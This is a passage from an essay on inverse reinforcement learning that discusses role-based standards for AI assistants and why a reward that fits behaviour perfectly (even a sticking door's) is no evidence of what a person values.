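Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a descriptive alternative in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, combines the results where a comparison is possible, and then decides. Decisions alone may reveal too little about these standards, so they suggest that language models could supply approximate knowledge of concepts such as helpfulness, within a more structured model of human thought.

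Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to meet standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This avoids having to find one complete reward for each person. A good assistant could help the smoker to quit without settling whether the craving or the wish to quit is the smoker's true preference. But someone still has to interpret the standards, and may need the person's choices and words to find out what would help them. The proposal therefore reduces what an analyst has to infer but still requires assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, which is close to Christiano's view.

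### What a perfect fit is worth

Methods without an inner loop make these problems easy to overlook, because a policy-first method would fit a reward even to a door, which has no values. Suppose the door sticks on 20% of dry days and 60% of wet days, and sticking doesn't affect the weather. If not sticking has reward zero, the method gives sticking a reward of $-1.39$ on dry days and $0.41$ on wet days. These rewards reproduce the door's behaviour exactly.

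A reward can also closely fit the behaviour of a person who acts from habit or fills in a form that offers only one convenient option. The good fit is therefore no evidence that the person values what the reward favours.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the loop-free diffusion method, describe the goal of inverse reinforcement learning as explaining the expert's behaviour through an underlying optimization principle. The softmax rule in their method assumes that the expert follows such a principle, so the method can't test whether that is true.

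Keeping the inner loop doesn't avoid this difficulty if the reward is flexible enough to fit anything. A restricted model can at least fail to fit. With the softmax planner and the discount of 0.9, for example, a state-only reward cannot reproduce the exercising person's 20% and 60%, so the record rules out the claim that this person cares only about being fit. If a restricted model does fit, and also predicts what the person does after a change, that is some evidence for that combination of planner and reward.

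Even then, the reward for exercising on an unfit day might reflect dislike of exercise, embarrassment at the gym or a promise to spend evenings with a child. To help, a health service would need to ask the person which it was, because it might try to reduce the embarrassment but should probably not interfere with the promise.
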